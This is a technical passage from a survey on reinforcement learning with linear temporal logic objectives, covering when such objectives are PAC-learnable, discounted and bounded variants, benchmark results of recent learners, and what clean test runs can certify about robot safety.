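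A single guarantee can cover both concerns in simpler settings. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) introduces the Uniform-PAC criterion, which limits, for every ε at once, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε. An algorithm that meets it makes only finitely many mistakes of any fixed size and has low regret. The criterion applies to tasks that run in episodes of limited length, and the paper leaves its extension to infinite horizons open.

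### Reporting the accuracy reached so far

A learner can also report the accuracy it can currently certify instead of promising to reach a chosen accuracy. Yang and colleagues call this a best-effort guarantee and cite the method of Ashok and colleagues as an example. Whenever the user stops it, the learner returns a policy π and a number ε such that V(π) ≥ V* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner has a lower bound L on the value of its policy and an upper bound U on the best value, then ε is U − L. The reported ε may be 1, which is uninformative because every policy satisfies that bound.

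Good policies can arrive long before good certificates. In the mirror-image environment for F h with p = 0.01, a learner that keeps trying a₁ sees its first exit after about 100 steps. If it knows that it is in one of the two environments, it then knows the right action. Without that knowledge, it has to use cautious estimates of the kind that Ashok and colleagues use, which subtract a margin c from every observed frequency. If a₁ is the right action and the frequencies match the true probabilities, the lower bound works out as

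L = (p − c) / (p + c).

For L to reach 0.9, c must fall to p/19. At an error probability of 0.01 per estimate, this takes about 8.3 million tries.

The cautious lower bound for a reachability objective does not depend on p_min, so a robot learning in an unfamiliar building can certify, for example, that its policy reaches the office with probability at least 0.9. It may be unable to certify that no policy does better, because an undiscovered exit from some end component could lead to the office. If the best probability is 0.9 and the robot can also wait at a charger, U may stay at 1 forever, which would keep ε from falling below 0.1.

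For safety formulas, the lower bound fails. However long the robot has stood still, its bay may have a slope too gentle to have moved it yet. Staying there may then satisfy G ¬*stairs* with probability 0, while moving to the other bay would satisfy it with probability 1. Unless the learner knows the graph or how small p_min can be, the only ε it can guarantee for staying is 1, no matter how many more steps pass without the robot moving.

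## Bounded, finite-trace and discounted versions of the logic

A designer can also avoid the intractability by changing the objective so that the distant future matters little or not at all. The designer can put deadlines in the formula, end every run after a fixed number of steps, or discount later events. A PAC guarantee is then possible in every environment, even without knowledge of p_min or the graph. But the guarantee covers only the changed objective, and a near-optimal policy for that objective can violate the original formula with probability 1.

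### Why finitary formulas are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their theorem by turning a finitary formula into an ordinary reward problem with a time limit:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton. Since a fixed number of steps settles the formula, the automaton has no cycles except at its terminal states.
2. Let H be the length of the longest path from the start to a terminal state. Every run then has its verdict within H steps.
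3. Form the product MDP. Give a reward of 1 when the run first enters the accepting state and 0 at every other step.
4. Run a PAC learner for H-step rewards on the product.

A run earns 1 in total if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the satisfaction probability. For the last step, Yang and colleagues use ORLC, an algorithm that Dann and others published in 2019. If the automaton has D states, the number of samples is at most

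Õ( ( |S|·D·|A|·H³/ε² + |S|²·D²·|A|·H⁴/ε ) · log(1/δ) ).

In the worst case, D is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But the bound contains no transition probabilities, so the learner can work out when to stop.

Rare transitions no longer matter because a policy has only H chances to encounter them. Suppose the objective in the mirror-image environments is to reach h within H steps. If p is below ε/H, even the best policy succeeds with probability below ε, so every policy is ε-optimal. If p is larger, the learner can try a₁ about (H/ε) · ln(1/(2δ)) times and toss a coin if it sees no exit. With H = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 46,000 samples are enough, whatever p is.

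The doubly exponential factor comes from using a general-purpose learner, which treats every product state as unknown. The automaton is already known, so only the environment's probabilities have to be estimated. As with Fu and Topcu's algorithm, the accuracy needed does not depend on the size of the automaton. With a generative model, the number of samples therefore depends on H but not on D.

### Deadlines in the formula

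Finitary requirements are long to write in plain LTL. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" needs a conjunction of 100 terms. Bounded LTL shortens such formulas by attaching time limits to the operators. For example, the version in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) has an "until" that applies only between two given time steps. Every bounded formula is equivalent to a finitary LTL formula, so the theorem applies to it.

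With G≤k for "at every step up to k" and F≤k for "within k steps", a designer could replace GF *charger* by

G≤1000 F≤50 *charger*.

This requires the robot to be at most 50 steps from its next charge at every step from 0 to 1,000. The horizon is 1,050, the sum of the two limits. The bounded formula may be closer to what the designer wants, since GF *charger* allows a million steps between charges. But a short formula can have a long horizon, because a time limit of a million takes only seven digits to write, and the sample bound above grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

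### Finite traces and reward machines

LTLf uses the operators of LTL but interprets them over finite runs, which changes the meaning of some formulas. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, point out that GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the end of the run. The last step has no later step, so F ("now or later") and G ("from now on") both refer to that step alone. For example, a robot that visits the charger only at the last step satisfies GF *charger*.

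Whether an LTLf objective is learnable depends on what ends the run. If every episode has at most H steps, with H fixed by the designer, the objective is finitary. If the agent may continue until its run so far satisfies the formula, the objective is to eventually reach an accepting state of the automaton. The lower bound for F h applies to this reachability objective even though every successful run is finite, because nothing limits how long success may take.

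Reward machines are automata that output a reward at each step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a reward machine with a fixed discount factor below 1 is PAC-learnable. Camacho and others showed in 2019 that without discounting or a time limit, reward machines can express guarantee and safety formulas, so the impossibility result applies to them too.

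| Objective | What it amounts to | PAC guarantee in every environment? |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf, at most H steps | Finitary formula | Yes |
| LTLf, no limit on length | Reachability | No |
| Reward machine, at most H steps | Finite-horizon reward | Yes |
| Reward machine, fixed discount | Discounted reward | Yes |
| Reward machine, no discount or limit | Includes reachability and safety | No |

### Operators that expire at random

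Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, proposed geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. They wanted to keep an advantage that formulas have over simple rewards, which they illustrated with an agent that has to reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. The second action is better for every p below 1, because the first always fails.

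With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty above 0.16 for each step in a bad state produces the right choice when p = 0.1. When p = 0.3, no penalty works, because the repeated penalties for being stuck outweigh the single certain penalty. The formula ¬*bad* U *goal* avoids the problem because the first visit to a bad state counts as failure and further visits make no difference.

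Write θ for the chance that an operator expires at each step. F_θ *office* is true if the robot delivers before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬*stairs* is true if it has not fallen by then. For a robot parked in a bay where it rolls down the stairs with probability r per step, the probability that G_θ ¬*stairs* is true is

θ / (θ + r − θr).

With θ = 0.001, the satisfaction probability under the discounted logic falls from 1 to 0.999 when r rises from 0 to one in a million. Under LTL, the same change lowers it from 1 to 0. Littman and colleagues conclude that, in an example like this, an error in r affects the result by at most a factor of about 1/θ².

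Alur and colleagues call the semantics of nested operators in the original proposal unclear. The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues defines these semantics formally. Each operator gets its own random sequence of expiry events, and the score of a run is the probability that the formula is true once these events are added to the run.

A robot that charges at every second step forever certainly satisfies GF *charger*, but for small θ it passes the test for G_θ F_θ *charger* with probability only about 2/3. The outer operator can expire at any step, which ends the test successfully. The inner operator causes a failure if it expires while the robot is away from the charger, and the robot is away half the time. The probability of passing is therefore about θ / (θ + θ/2). If a risky dash past the stairwell would let the robot charge at every step, the learner will choose the dash whenever it succeeds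 with probability above about 2/3. With θ = 0.001, lowering only the inner operator's chance of expiring to one in a million raises the safe routine's score to 0.9995.

That remedy makes the guarantee more expensive. The proof of PAC-learnability uses the fact that nothing later matters once all operators expire at the same step. If their expiry probabilities are θ₁, θ₂ and so on, this gives the horizon

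H = ln ε / ln(1 − θ₁θ₂…).

For ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.001, the horizon is about 3,000 steps with one operator and 3 million with two. With the slower inner operator, it is 3 billion.

### Discounted satisfaction values

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) replaced true and false with a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when good things happen sooner. It studied systems without probabilities. Alur and colleagues applied the idea to unknown MDPs, where the objective is to maximise the expected score, and required every temporal operator to have a discount factor λ below 1.

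| Formula | Score of a run |
|---|---|
| F_λ p | λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does |
| G_λ p | 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | The higher of the two scores |

For a single F or G, discounted LTL gives the same expected score as geometric LTL with θ = 1 − λ. The two logics differ when formulas combine operators, because geometric LTL uses probabilities and discounted LTL takes the minimum or maximum of scores.

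Taking the minimum can reward compromises that violate the LTL formula. G ¬*office* ∧ F *office* is a contradiction, so its satisfaction probability is always 0. In the discounted version, a robot that first enters the office at step n scores the lower of 1 − λⁿ and λⁿ. With λ = 0.99, it does best by entering at step 69, for a score of almost 1/2. With λ = 0.999, it does best by waiting about 693 steps. The best policy has to count these steps, so its memory grows as λ approaches 1.

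With several discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory. Suppose a robot waits k steps for a door that opens at random, then charges for m steps and finally moves to the office for good. The formula F_λ₁ G_λ₂ *charger* ∧ F_λ₂ *office*, with λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, gives it the lower of

0.9ᵏ · (1 − 0.99ᵐ) and 0.99ᵏ⁺ᵐ.

The first score drops faster as the wait gets longer, so the robot should charge longer to balance them. The best m is about 69 with no wait, 127 after ten steps and 475 after fifty. Since the wait has no upper limit, no finite memory is enough to choose the best m every time.

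A near-optimal policy needs only finite memory, because two runs that agree for T steps differ in score by at most λᵀ, where λ is the largest discount factor. For λ = 0.99 and a tolerance of ε = 0.05, T = 299 is enough. The PAC learner of Alur and colleagues unrolls the environment for T steps, stores the full history of labels in each state, and gives the score as a reward at the end. This proves learnability, but the method is impractical because four possible labels give about 10¹⁸⁰ histories of length 299.

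If all operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine can reproduce the score exactly. For F_λ *office* and G_λ ¬*stairs*, the machine works like the average-reward machines for reachability and safety, but with a reward of 1 − λ per step instead of 1. If the robot first delivers at step n, the discounted total for F_λ *office* is λⁿ, which matches the formula's score. To combine two formulas, the machine tracks the difference between their scores relative to the reward still available. Once the difference is so large that the lower score can no longer overtake the higher one, the machine stops comparing them and follows the one that determines the result. Alur and colleagues prove that this requires only finitely many states. An optimal policy with finite memory therefore exists, and standard planning methods can find it when the environment is known.

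Alur and colleagues left open how to plan exactly in a known MDP when there are several discount factors. Approximate planning is possible because a planner can unroll the known environment for T steps, just as the learner does.

For systems without probabilities, Almagor and colleagues showed that an algorithm can decide whether every run scores at least a given threshold. With exponential discounting, the problem is in PSPACE, like ordinary LTL model checking. But if formulas may also average two scores, it becomes undecidable whether every possible run scores above a threshold. Averaging lets a formula compare two counts: for blocks of i and j repeated letters, one can write a formula whose score is

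1/2 − |λⁱ − λʲ| / 2.

The score is 1/2 when i = j and lower otherwise. Formulas of this kind can check each step of a machine with two counters, and no algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) states that checking a given system against a threshold is undecidable too once averaging is allowed. These results are about exact thresholds, and if every temporal operator is discounted, a long enough prefix still determines a run's score to any desired accuracy.

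### The continuity criterion

The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues gives uniform continuity as a general condition for learnability. An objective, which assigns a score to every infinite run, is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

G ¬*stairs* fails this test for every H, because a run that never falls scores 1, while a run that is identical for H steps and then falls scores 0. A discounted sum passes because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after step H add at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this bound is below 0.05 when H ≥ 757.

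Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples. They keep the first H steps of each run, replace the rest with a fixed, arbitrary continuation, and use the score of the resulting run. This new score depends only on the first H steps and differs from the original by at most a small error. A learner can then treat each history as a state, give the score as a reward at step H, and use ORLC as before.

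For LTL, the continuity condition holds for exactly the learnable formulas. A formula's score is always 0 or 1, so two scores within 1/2 of each other must be equal. A continuous LTL objective therefore has a horizon by which its truth is determined, so it is finitary by definition.

A learner also has to find H, which it can do if the objective is computable. This means that a program can read a run step by step and, for any requested accuracy, output a close enough score after finitely many steps. The learner tries H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, running the program on every possible sequence of H steps, until the program can score every sequence without reading past step H. Yang and colleagues prove that this search always ends, so every computable objective is PAC-learnable with finite computation and finitely many samples, though the theorem gives no practical bound on either.

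The criterion covers discounted reward machines and geometric LTL. It also covers Bozkurt and colleagues' reward scheme for any fixed pair of discount factors, although the guarantee then applies only to the discounted score.

Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep growing, and 1 to every other sequence. The objective is discontinuous at that sequence, but a policy with finite memory in a finite environment has probability 0 of producing it, so a learner can output any such policy without taking any samples. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in use that resembles this one.

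Yang's thesis extends the framework to uncomputable objectives by writing them as limits of computable ones. For example, G ¬*stairs* is the limit of "no fall in the first n steps" as n grows. GF *charger* needs two nested limits of "a charge between steps m and n", first as n grows and then as m grows. Yang calls an objective limit PAC-learnable if a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives approximates it in a suitable sense, and gives sufficient conditions for this. As with other guarantees in the limit, the learner can't determine how far along the sequence it has to go.

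### What the changed objective misses

The insensitivity that makes these objectives learnable also hides slow failures. For example, the robot could park in a level bay or in one that slopes towards the stairs. The table gives the score for staying in each.

| Objective | Level bay | Slope with r = 0.000001 | Slope with r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬*stairs* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No fall in the first 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.999 | 0.37 |
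| Geometric LTL, θ = 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Discounted LTL, λ = 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

With ε = 0.01, parking on the gentler slope is near-optimal under all three substitutes. But if the robot stays there forever, it falls with probability 1, and it could have been safe forever in the level bay. Alur and colleagues use a similar example to argue for discounting, because every policy scores well when the hazard is small enough. With a longer horizon or a larger discount factor, gentler slopes affect the score, but for any fixed setting some slopes are too gentle to affect it much.

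Even an exactly optimal policy can violate the original formula. With λ = 0.999 in both operators of G_λ F_λ *charger*, a robot that starts in the hall, one step from the charger, can score at most 0.999 because it isn't charging at the start. It achieves this score if it goes straight to the charger and then returns to it at every second step forever. It achieves the same score if it follows this routine for 10,000 steps and then never charges again, because only the largest discounted gap affects the score, and the endless gap at the end has a weight of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. Both policies are optimal, but the second violates GF *charger* with probability 1.

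One argument for these objectives is that every real deployment ends. If a robot will be scrapped after five years, what it would do in the sixth doesn't matter, and the infinite run in LTL is only a convenient idealisation. A formula with a five-year deadline then describes the task more accurately than the original LTL formula. A single geometric operator can also be read naturally as a requirement on a robot whose service ends at each step with probability θ.

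This defence works only if the horizon in the formula matches the real one. A policy that is optimal for 1,000 steps has no reason to keep the robot off the stairs at step 1,001, so nobody should let it run on. A realistic horizon can also need a huge number of samples. In the mirror-image environments with a deadline of H steps, no policy is ε-optimal in both once the best one succeeds with probability above 2ε, which happens when p exceeds about 2ε/H. The original lower bound then requires roughly

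(H / 2ε) · ln(1/(2δ))

samples. For five years at one step per second, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18 billion steps. A single robot would need more than 500 years to collect them, and a fleet of a thousand about seven months.

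## How learning algorithms perform on temporal logic tasks

Alur and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result for safety, also observed that learning from LTL formulas often works in practice. Recent results with neural-network learners support this. On simulated robots, the best learners complete most tasks in more than 90% of test runs, including tasks whose formulas did not appear in training. However, the tests last at most 10,000 steps and were not designed to include rare events. They mostly measure performance on tasks with a deadline, which are learnable according to the theory. The main obstacle in these tests is that an untrained agent almost never receives a reward.

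### Why the reward rarely arrives

When a learner's reward comes from the automaton, it receives none until the automaton makes an accepting move. Suppose the delivery robot has to visit six rooms in a fixed order, and moving at random gives it a one-in-ten chance of completing each stage in time. It then completes all six stages about once in a million episodes, and until that happens the rewards give it no basis for choosing one action over another.

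This can happen even in a building without any randomness, so it is a separate problem from a small p_min. A learner that keeps a table of states can steer towards those it has not tried, as Fu and Topcu's algorithm does, but a robot with range sensors and continuous joint angles has far too many states to list in a table.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, illustrate the problem with a car that travels at 10 metres per second and has to stop in a parking area without touching the grass beyond it. A constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared satisfies the formula with probability 1, and any other value with probability 0. A learner that tries 1 and then 2, and sees only whether the formula held, cannot tell that braking harder would help. Useful feedback is even rarer with more complex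 formulas. In one of their tasks, a cart has to bring the tip of a hinged pole to one height and then another while staying within speed and position limits. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition gives a reward.

### Practising subgoals instead of whole formulas

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, avoid most of this problem by training on short pieces of tasks. In each episode, the agent is given a random sequence of goals, such as "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow". It receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Training starts with single goals and moves on to longer sequences once the agent succeeds often enough.

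At test time, the program translates a new formula into a limit-deterministic automaton and lists the paths that lead to an accepting cycle. Each path gives a sequence of things to reach and avoid. The agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

Jackermeier and Abate tested learning algorithms on 16 formulas in three environments after 15 million training steps. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. In ZoneEnv, a robot steers between coloured zones using range sensors, and a typical task is F(*green* ∧ (¬*blue* U *yellow*)) ∧ F *magenta*. FlatWorld has overlapping coloured regions. Of the two baselines, LTL2Action feeds the structure of the formula into a neural network, and GCRL-LTL learns to reach one proposition at a time and plans a route through the automaton. The table gives the range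 of success rates across formulas in each environment.

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| ZoneEnv | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

Automaton size did not predict difficulty well. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of runs on a LetterWorld formula with 656 automaton states, but in only 82% on ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which has a tiny automaton and many letters to avoid. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that difficulty depends mainly on the environment. They also acknowledge that DeepLTL can't handle formulas whose automata are too large to build.

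In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) train the agent on single subgoals. Their method, GenZ-LTL, treats everything the agent must avoid as a hard constraint instead of a penalty to weigh against the reward. A second value function estimates the worst future violation. On four long ZoneEnv formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs on average, compared with 87% for DeepLTL. In LetterWorld, their tests found lower success rates for DeepLTL than its developers had reported, for example 81% instead of 97% on one formula. Guo and colleagues made every policy choose its actions deterministically, which may explain part of the difference.

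An agent that considers only the current subgoal can make later ones impossible. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, tested this with a version of ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. Their method, StructLTL, describes each subgoal with a short logical formula, such as "a and not c", and lets the network take later subgoals into account. They also built a warehouse environment where a robot moves crates and vases, so that several propositions can be true at the same time.

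| Tasks | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified ZoneEnv, five tasks | 85–96% | 92–100% | 93–99% |
| Modified ZoneEnv, three tasks that require planning ahead | 78–89% | 49–65% | 92–94% |
| Warehouse, ten tasks | 52–99% | 6–99% | 80–99% |

(GenZ-LTL normally simplifies the sensor readings for each subgoal. The simplification does not work in the warehouse, so the last row shows a variant without it.)

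A disappearing zone is the kind of irreversible event that makes LTL objectives hard in theory. Here, though, it happens every time the robot enters a purple zone, so the robot encounters it often in training and can learn to avoid it.

These methods can have high success rates without maximising the satisfaction probability. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they prefer a fast policy to a slightly more reliable one, and they state that the result may not be probability-optimal. With the discount factor of 0.998 that they use in ZoneEnv, the delivery robot would still pass the stairwell when the fire door opens only one step in a hundred, because choosing the detour requires a factor above about 0.9989.

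They also consider eventual discounting, which discounts only the accepting steps. In that case the shortfall from the best satisfaction probability is at most

2 · ln(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. For γ = 0.998 the first two factors come to 0.004. But if some policy relies on a charger that breaks for good after a million charges on average, O is about a million and the bound is about 4,000, which guarantees nothing.

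### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight replay gets rewards from failed attempts. If a robot sets out for the office and ends up in the kitchen, the learner stores the attempt as a successful trip to the kitchen. It learns how to get to places and can use this when the office is the goal.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines hindsight replay with an automaton. For each automaton state, its algorithm, ACQL, extracts the goals that make progress and the conditions that must hold. One network estimates future reward, and another estimates the lowest safety margin the robot will reach. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated safety margin is acceptable.

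The experiments used a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, each trained for 5 million steps on each of five tasks. The two baselines were the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which learns a separate policy for every subgoal and penalises unsafe steps, and CRM-RS, which uses a reward machine with shaped rewards and counterfactual replay. The table gives the range of success rates across the three robots.

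| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal, then another | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
| Reach two goals in any order | 93–99% | 76–100% | 0–61% |
| Reach a goal and never enter the obstacle region | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Avoid the obstacle region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Alternate between two goals forever and never enter the obstacle region | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

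Hindsight replay accounts for much of ACQL's success. Without it, the average success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The safety network also matters. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest margin with a discounted sum of safety costs, the success rate on the tasks with obstacles fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

The poor results of CRM-RS suggest a limit to counterfactual replay, which reuses each step for every automaton state, as Shao's counterfactual imagining does. Counterfactual replay can save many samples when the robot already reaches the relevant places. But if the robot never gets near a goal, there is no useful step to reinterpret. Hindsight replay can still help in that case, because it can treat any place the robot reached as a goal.

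ACQL provably converges in finite environments when the discount factor for safety rises gradually to 1, much as the discount factors do in Le and colleagues' algorithm. The proof establishes convergence only in the limit and does not bound the number of samples needed. ACQL also requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle persistence formulas such as FG *charger*.

### Giving the learner a direction

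Reward shaping adds small rewards for getting closer to a goal. A designer who does this carelessly can change which policy is best, for example by paying the robot to approach the office again and again. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ that is higher for more promising states and adds

γ · Φ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

to the reward for each step from (s, q) to (s′, q′). Over an infinite run the discounted terms cancel except for −Φ at the start, which is the same for every policy.

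Some earlier methods let Φ depend only on the automaton state. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlatoLTL* that such a function stays constant while the robot works on a subgoal, so it gives no guidance toward completing it. Their Φ also measures roughly how close the robot is to satisfying the current subgoal. They combine it with a network that takes positions and angles as task parameters, so "move the cube to x" does not need a separate proposition for each x. In their hardest robotics environment, the two changes together raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97%.

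The cancellation preserves only the ranking of policies under the original discounted reward. If the stairwell ranked above the detour under that reward, it still does after shaping.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin use the simulator to calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. To make this possible, they replace each true-or-false label with a probability that changes smoothly. For a proposition of the form g(s) > 0, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))). The automaton then has a probability distribution over its states instead of a single current state.

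The four simulated robots were a cart with a pole and robots with one, two and four legs. The legged robots had to keep the torso above a critical height at every step, rise above a higher mark infinitely often, and reach a set speed and later stop. On the cart and the one-legged robot, the learners that used these gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. PPO, a standard learner that doesn't use them, needed the full 100 million steps on the one-legged robot. SAC, another standard learner, never earned a meaningful reward on the cart. On simplified formulas, every learner eventually exceeded 0.9 in all four environments, so the complexity of the formulas caused most of the difficulty.

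The method needs a simulator whose equations the learner can differentiate, which provides far more information than sampled transitions do. In the basic model, the present state and action also fully determine the next state. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about learning in an unknown environment with random hazards.

### Judging an endless task from a finite run

Most of the success rates above concern guarantee formulas, which the developers call finite-horizon tasks. One completed run proves such a formula true, so the success rate estimates a lower limit on the satisfaction probability. No policy can exceed 100%, so one that succeeds in 98% of runs is at most about two percentage points below optimal. The success rate can be used to check a finished policy, but it does not tell a user in advance how long to train.

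Finite-horizon tests change the objective, which is easy to miss from the name. F *green* is satisfied if the agent reaches green at any time, but a test with 1,000-step episodes measures only whether it does so within that limit. This is a finitary objective, for which a PAC guarantee exists.

No finite run can prove a recurrence or persistence formula, so the developers use substitutes.

| Learner | What the test measures | Example |
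|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | Completed rounds per episode | 4.2 rounds for GF *blue* ∧ GF *green*, against 3.1 for GCRL-LTL |
| DeepLTL | Steps in the target zone after committing to it | 563 for FG *blue*, against 266 for GCRL-LTL |
| StructLTL | Accepting visits in 1,000 steps | Highest count on 16 of 18 formulas |
| ACQL | At least one full loop and no violation in 1,000 steps | 63–83% of runs |
| Differentiable rewards | Discounted return | Above 0.9 for the two-legged robot |

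These measures can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one robot completes eight rounds in half of its runs and gets stuck immediately in the other half, while a slower robot completes four rounds in every run. Both average four rounds, but the first satisfies the recurrence formula with probability at most 1/2, while the second may satisfy it with probability 1. ACQL's test would pass a robot that completes one loop and then stops forever. Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run cannot meaningfully show whether a robot satisfies the looping task. The discounted return only approximates the satisfaction probability.

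The main experiments also give the learner a correct labelling function, so the robot always knows whether it is in a blue zone. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) instead trains the policy together with a network that recognises propositions from raw observations. Previous work has rarely attempted this more realistic setting, because the agent must learn both tasks at once.

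### Longer runs and rarer events

Guo and colleagues tested agents on endless tasks, using test episodes that were ten times as long as the training episodes and lasted 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. They counted the runs that entered a forbidden zone.

| Formula | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF *blue* ∧ GF *green* ∧ G ¬(*yellow* ∨ *magenta*) | 37% | 39% | 7% |
| GF *blue* ∧ GF *yellow* ∧ GF *green* ∧ G ¬*magenta* | 40% | 38% | 3% |
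| FG *yellow* ∧ G ¬(*green* ∨ *blue* ∨ *magenta*) | 14% | 13% | 3% |

A short test would have missed most of these violations. If the risk is the same at every step, DeepLTL's 39% violation rate on the first formula would be only about 5% in an episode of 1,000 steps. By the same calculation, GenZ-LTL's 7% would rise to about 52% after 100,000 steps and 99.9% after a million. The real increase could be slower, because every run has a new layout and the robot may be permanently safe in some of them.

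In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL's violation rate was 0% over 750 steps, and that result may extend to infinite runs. There are 294 combinations of the grid's 49 squares and the automaton's six states. If moves never fail and the agent's choice depends only on its square and the automaton state, the agent must repeat a combination within 294 steps and then follow the same loop forever. Under these assumptions, a run that stays safe for 750 steps in a given layout will always stay safe. The grid also wraps around at the edges, so no square is more than six moves from any other. This small, predictable environment has none of the features that the impossibility proofs use.

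DeepLTL's published success rates would look the same with or without a hazard that strikes on average once in ten million steps. The evaluation used 2,500 episodes per formula, or at most 2.5 million steps in ZoneEnv, so it would miss such a hazard with probability at least 78%. Even the 15 million training steps would miss it with probability 22%.

GenZ-LTL abandons subgoals that seem impossible, a sensible heuristic that can fail when the events it depends on are rare. In one test, the robot could either reach a place that was both blue and green, which did not exist, or go to a magenta zone. The other learners got stuck looking for the first. GenZ-LTL switched to magenta after a time limit based on the longest time any subgoal had taken in training. A robot with the same rule would also give up on a fire door that opens once in a million steps, even if the only reliable route went through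 it.

Remedies for sparse reward do not help with hazards that never appear in training. Hindsight replay can reinterpret only what the robot has experienced, and shaping guides the robot towards goals the designer already knows. Neither can reveal that a parking bay slopes slightly. To test Alur and colleagues' observation where the theory predicts trouble, experimenters would have to make a decisive event progressively rarer while keeping the rest of the task the same. Yang and colleagues did this in their small tabular environments and found that the number of samples needed rose as the event became rarer.

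## What can be guaranteed about safety requirements

Testing can show that a robot is unlikely to fall down the stairs in its next thousand steps, but it can't show that the robot will never fall, however long the testing lasts. A guarantee for an endless run depends on knowledge of the environment, unless the requirement concerns only the agent's own actions.

### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call a learned policy safe may be making any of four claims. For the requirement G ¬*stairs*, with V(π) as the policy's satisfaction probability and V* as the best achievable, they are:

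| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| The policy is near-optimal | V(π) ≥ V* − ε |
| The policy meets a stated probability | V(π) ≥ 1 − p |
| The policy is safe for n steps | The probability of no fall in the first n steps is at least 1 − p |
| The policy is safe forever | V(π) = 1 |

A PAC guarantee ensures only near-optimality, which can be worthless when no policy is safe. For example, if every floor in a building slopes slightly towards the stairs, every policy ends in a fall with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the requirement never to fall is then 0, so every policy is optimal.

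Safety for n steps is a much weaker guarantee than safety forever. For example, a robot parked on a very gentle slope will probably stay safe for n steps, but it is certain to fall eventually.

The theorems on safety specifications concern near-optimality, but the same argument shows that samples alone cannot certify a given probability of staying safe forever. A robot whose chance of failure at each step is too small to show up in the samples could receive the same certificate, even though it would almost surely fail eventually. Without further knowledge of the environment, samples can support only a claim about a limited number of steps.

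### What a million uneventful steps prove

Suppose a finished policy runs for a million steps without a fall, and every step carries the same unknown probability h of a fall. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − h)^1,000,000, which drops below 5% when h exceeds about 3 in a million. With 95% confidence, h is therefore at most 3 in a million. After N clean steps, the corresponding upper bound on the risk of a mission of H steps is

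1 − 0.05^(H/N).

For N = 1,000,000, this gives:

| Mission length in steps | Upper bound on the risk of a fall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

These are upper bounds, not estimates, since the true hazard may be zero. But for a mission as long as the test, the upper bound on the risk is always 95%. To show with the same confidence that the risk over a million steps is at most 1%, the robot would need about 298 million steps without a violation.

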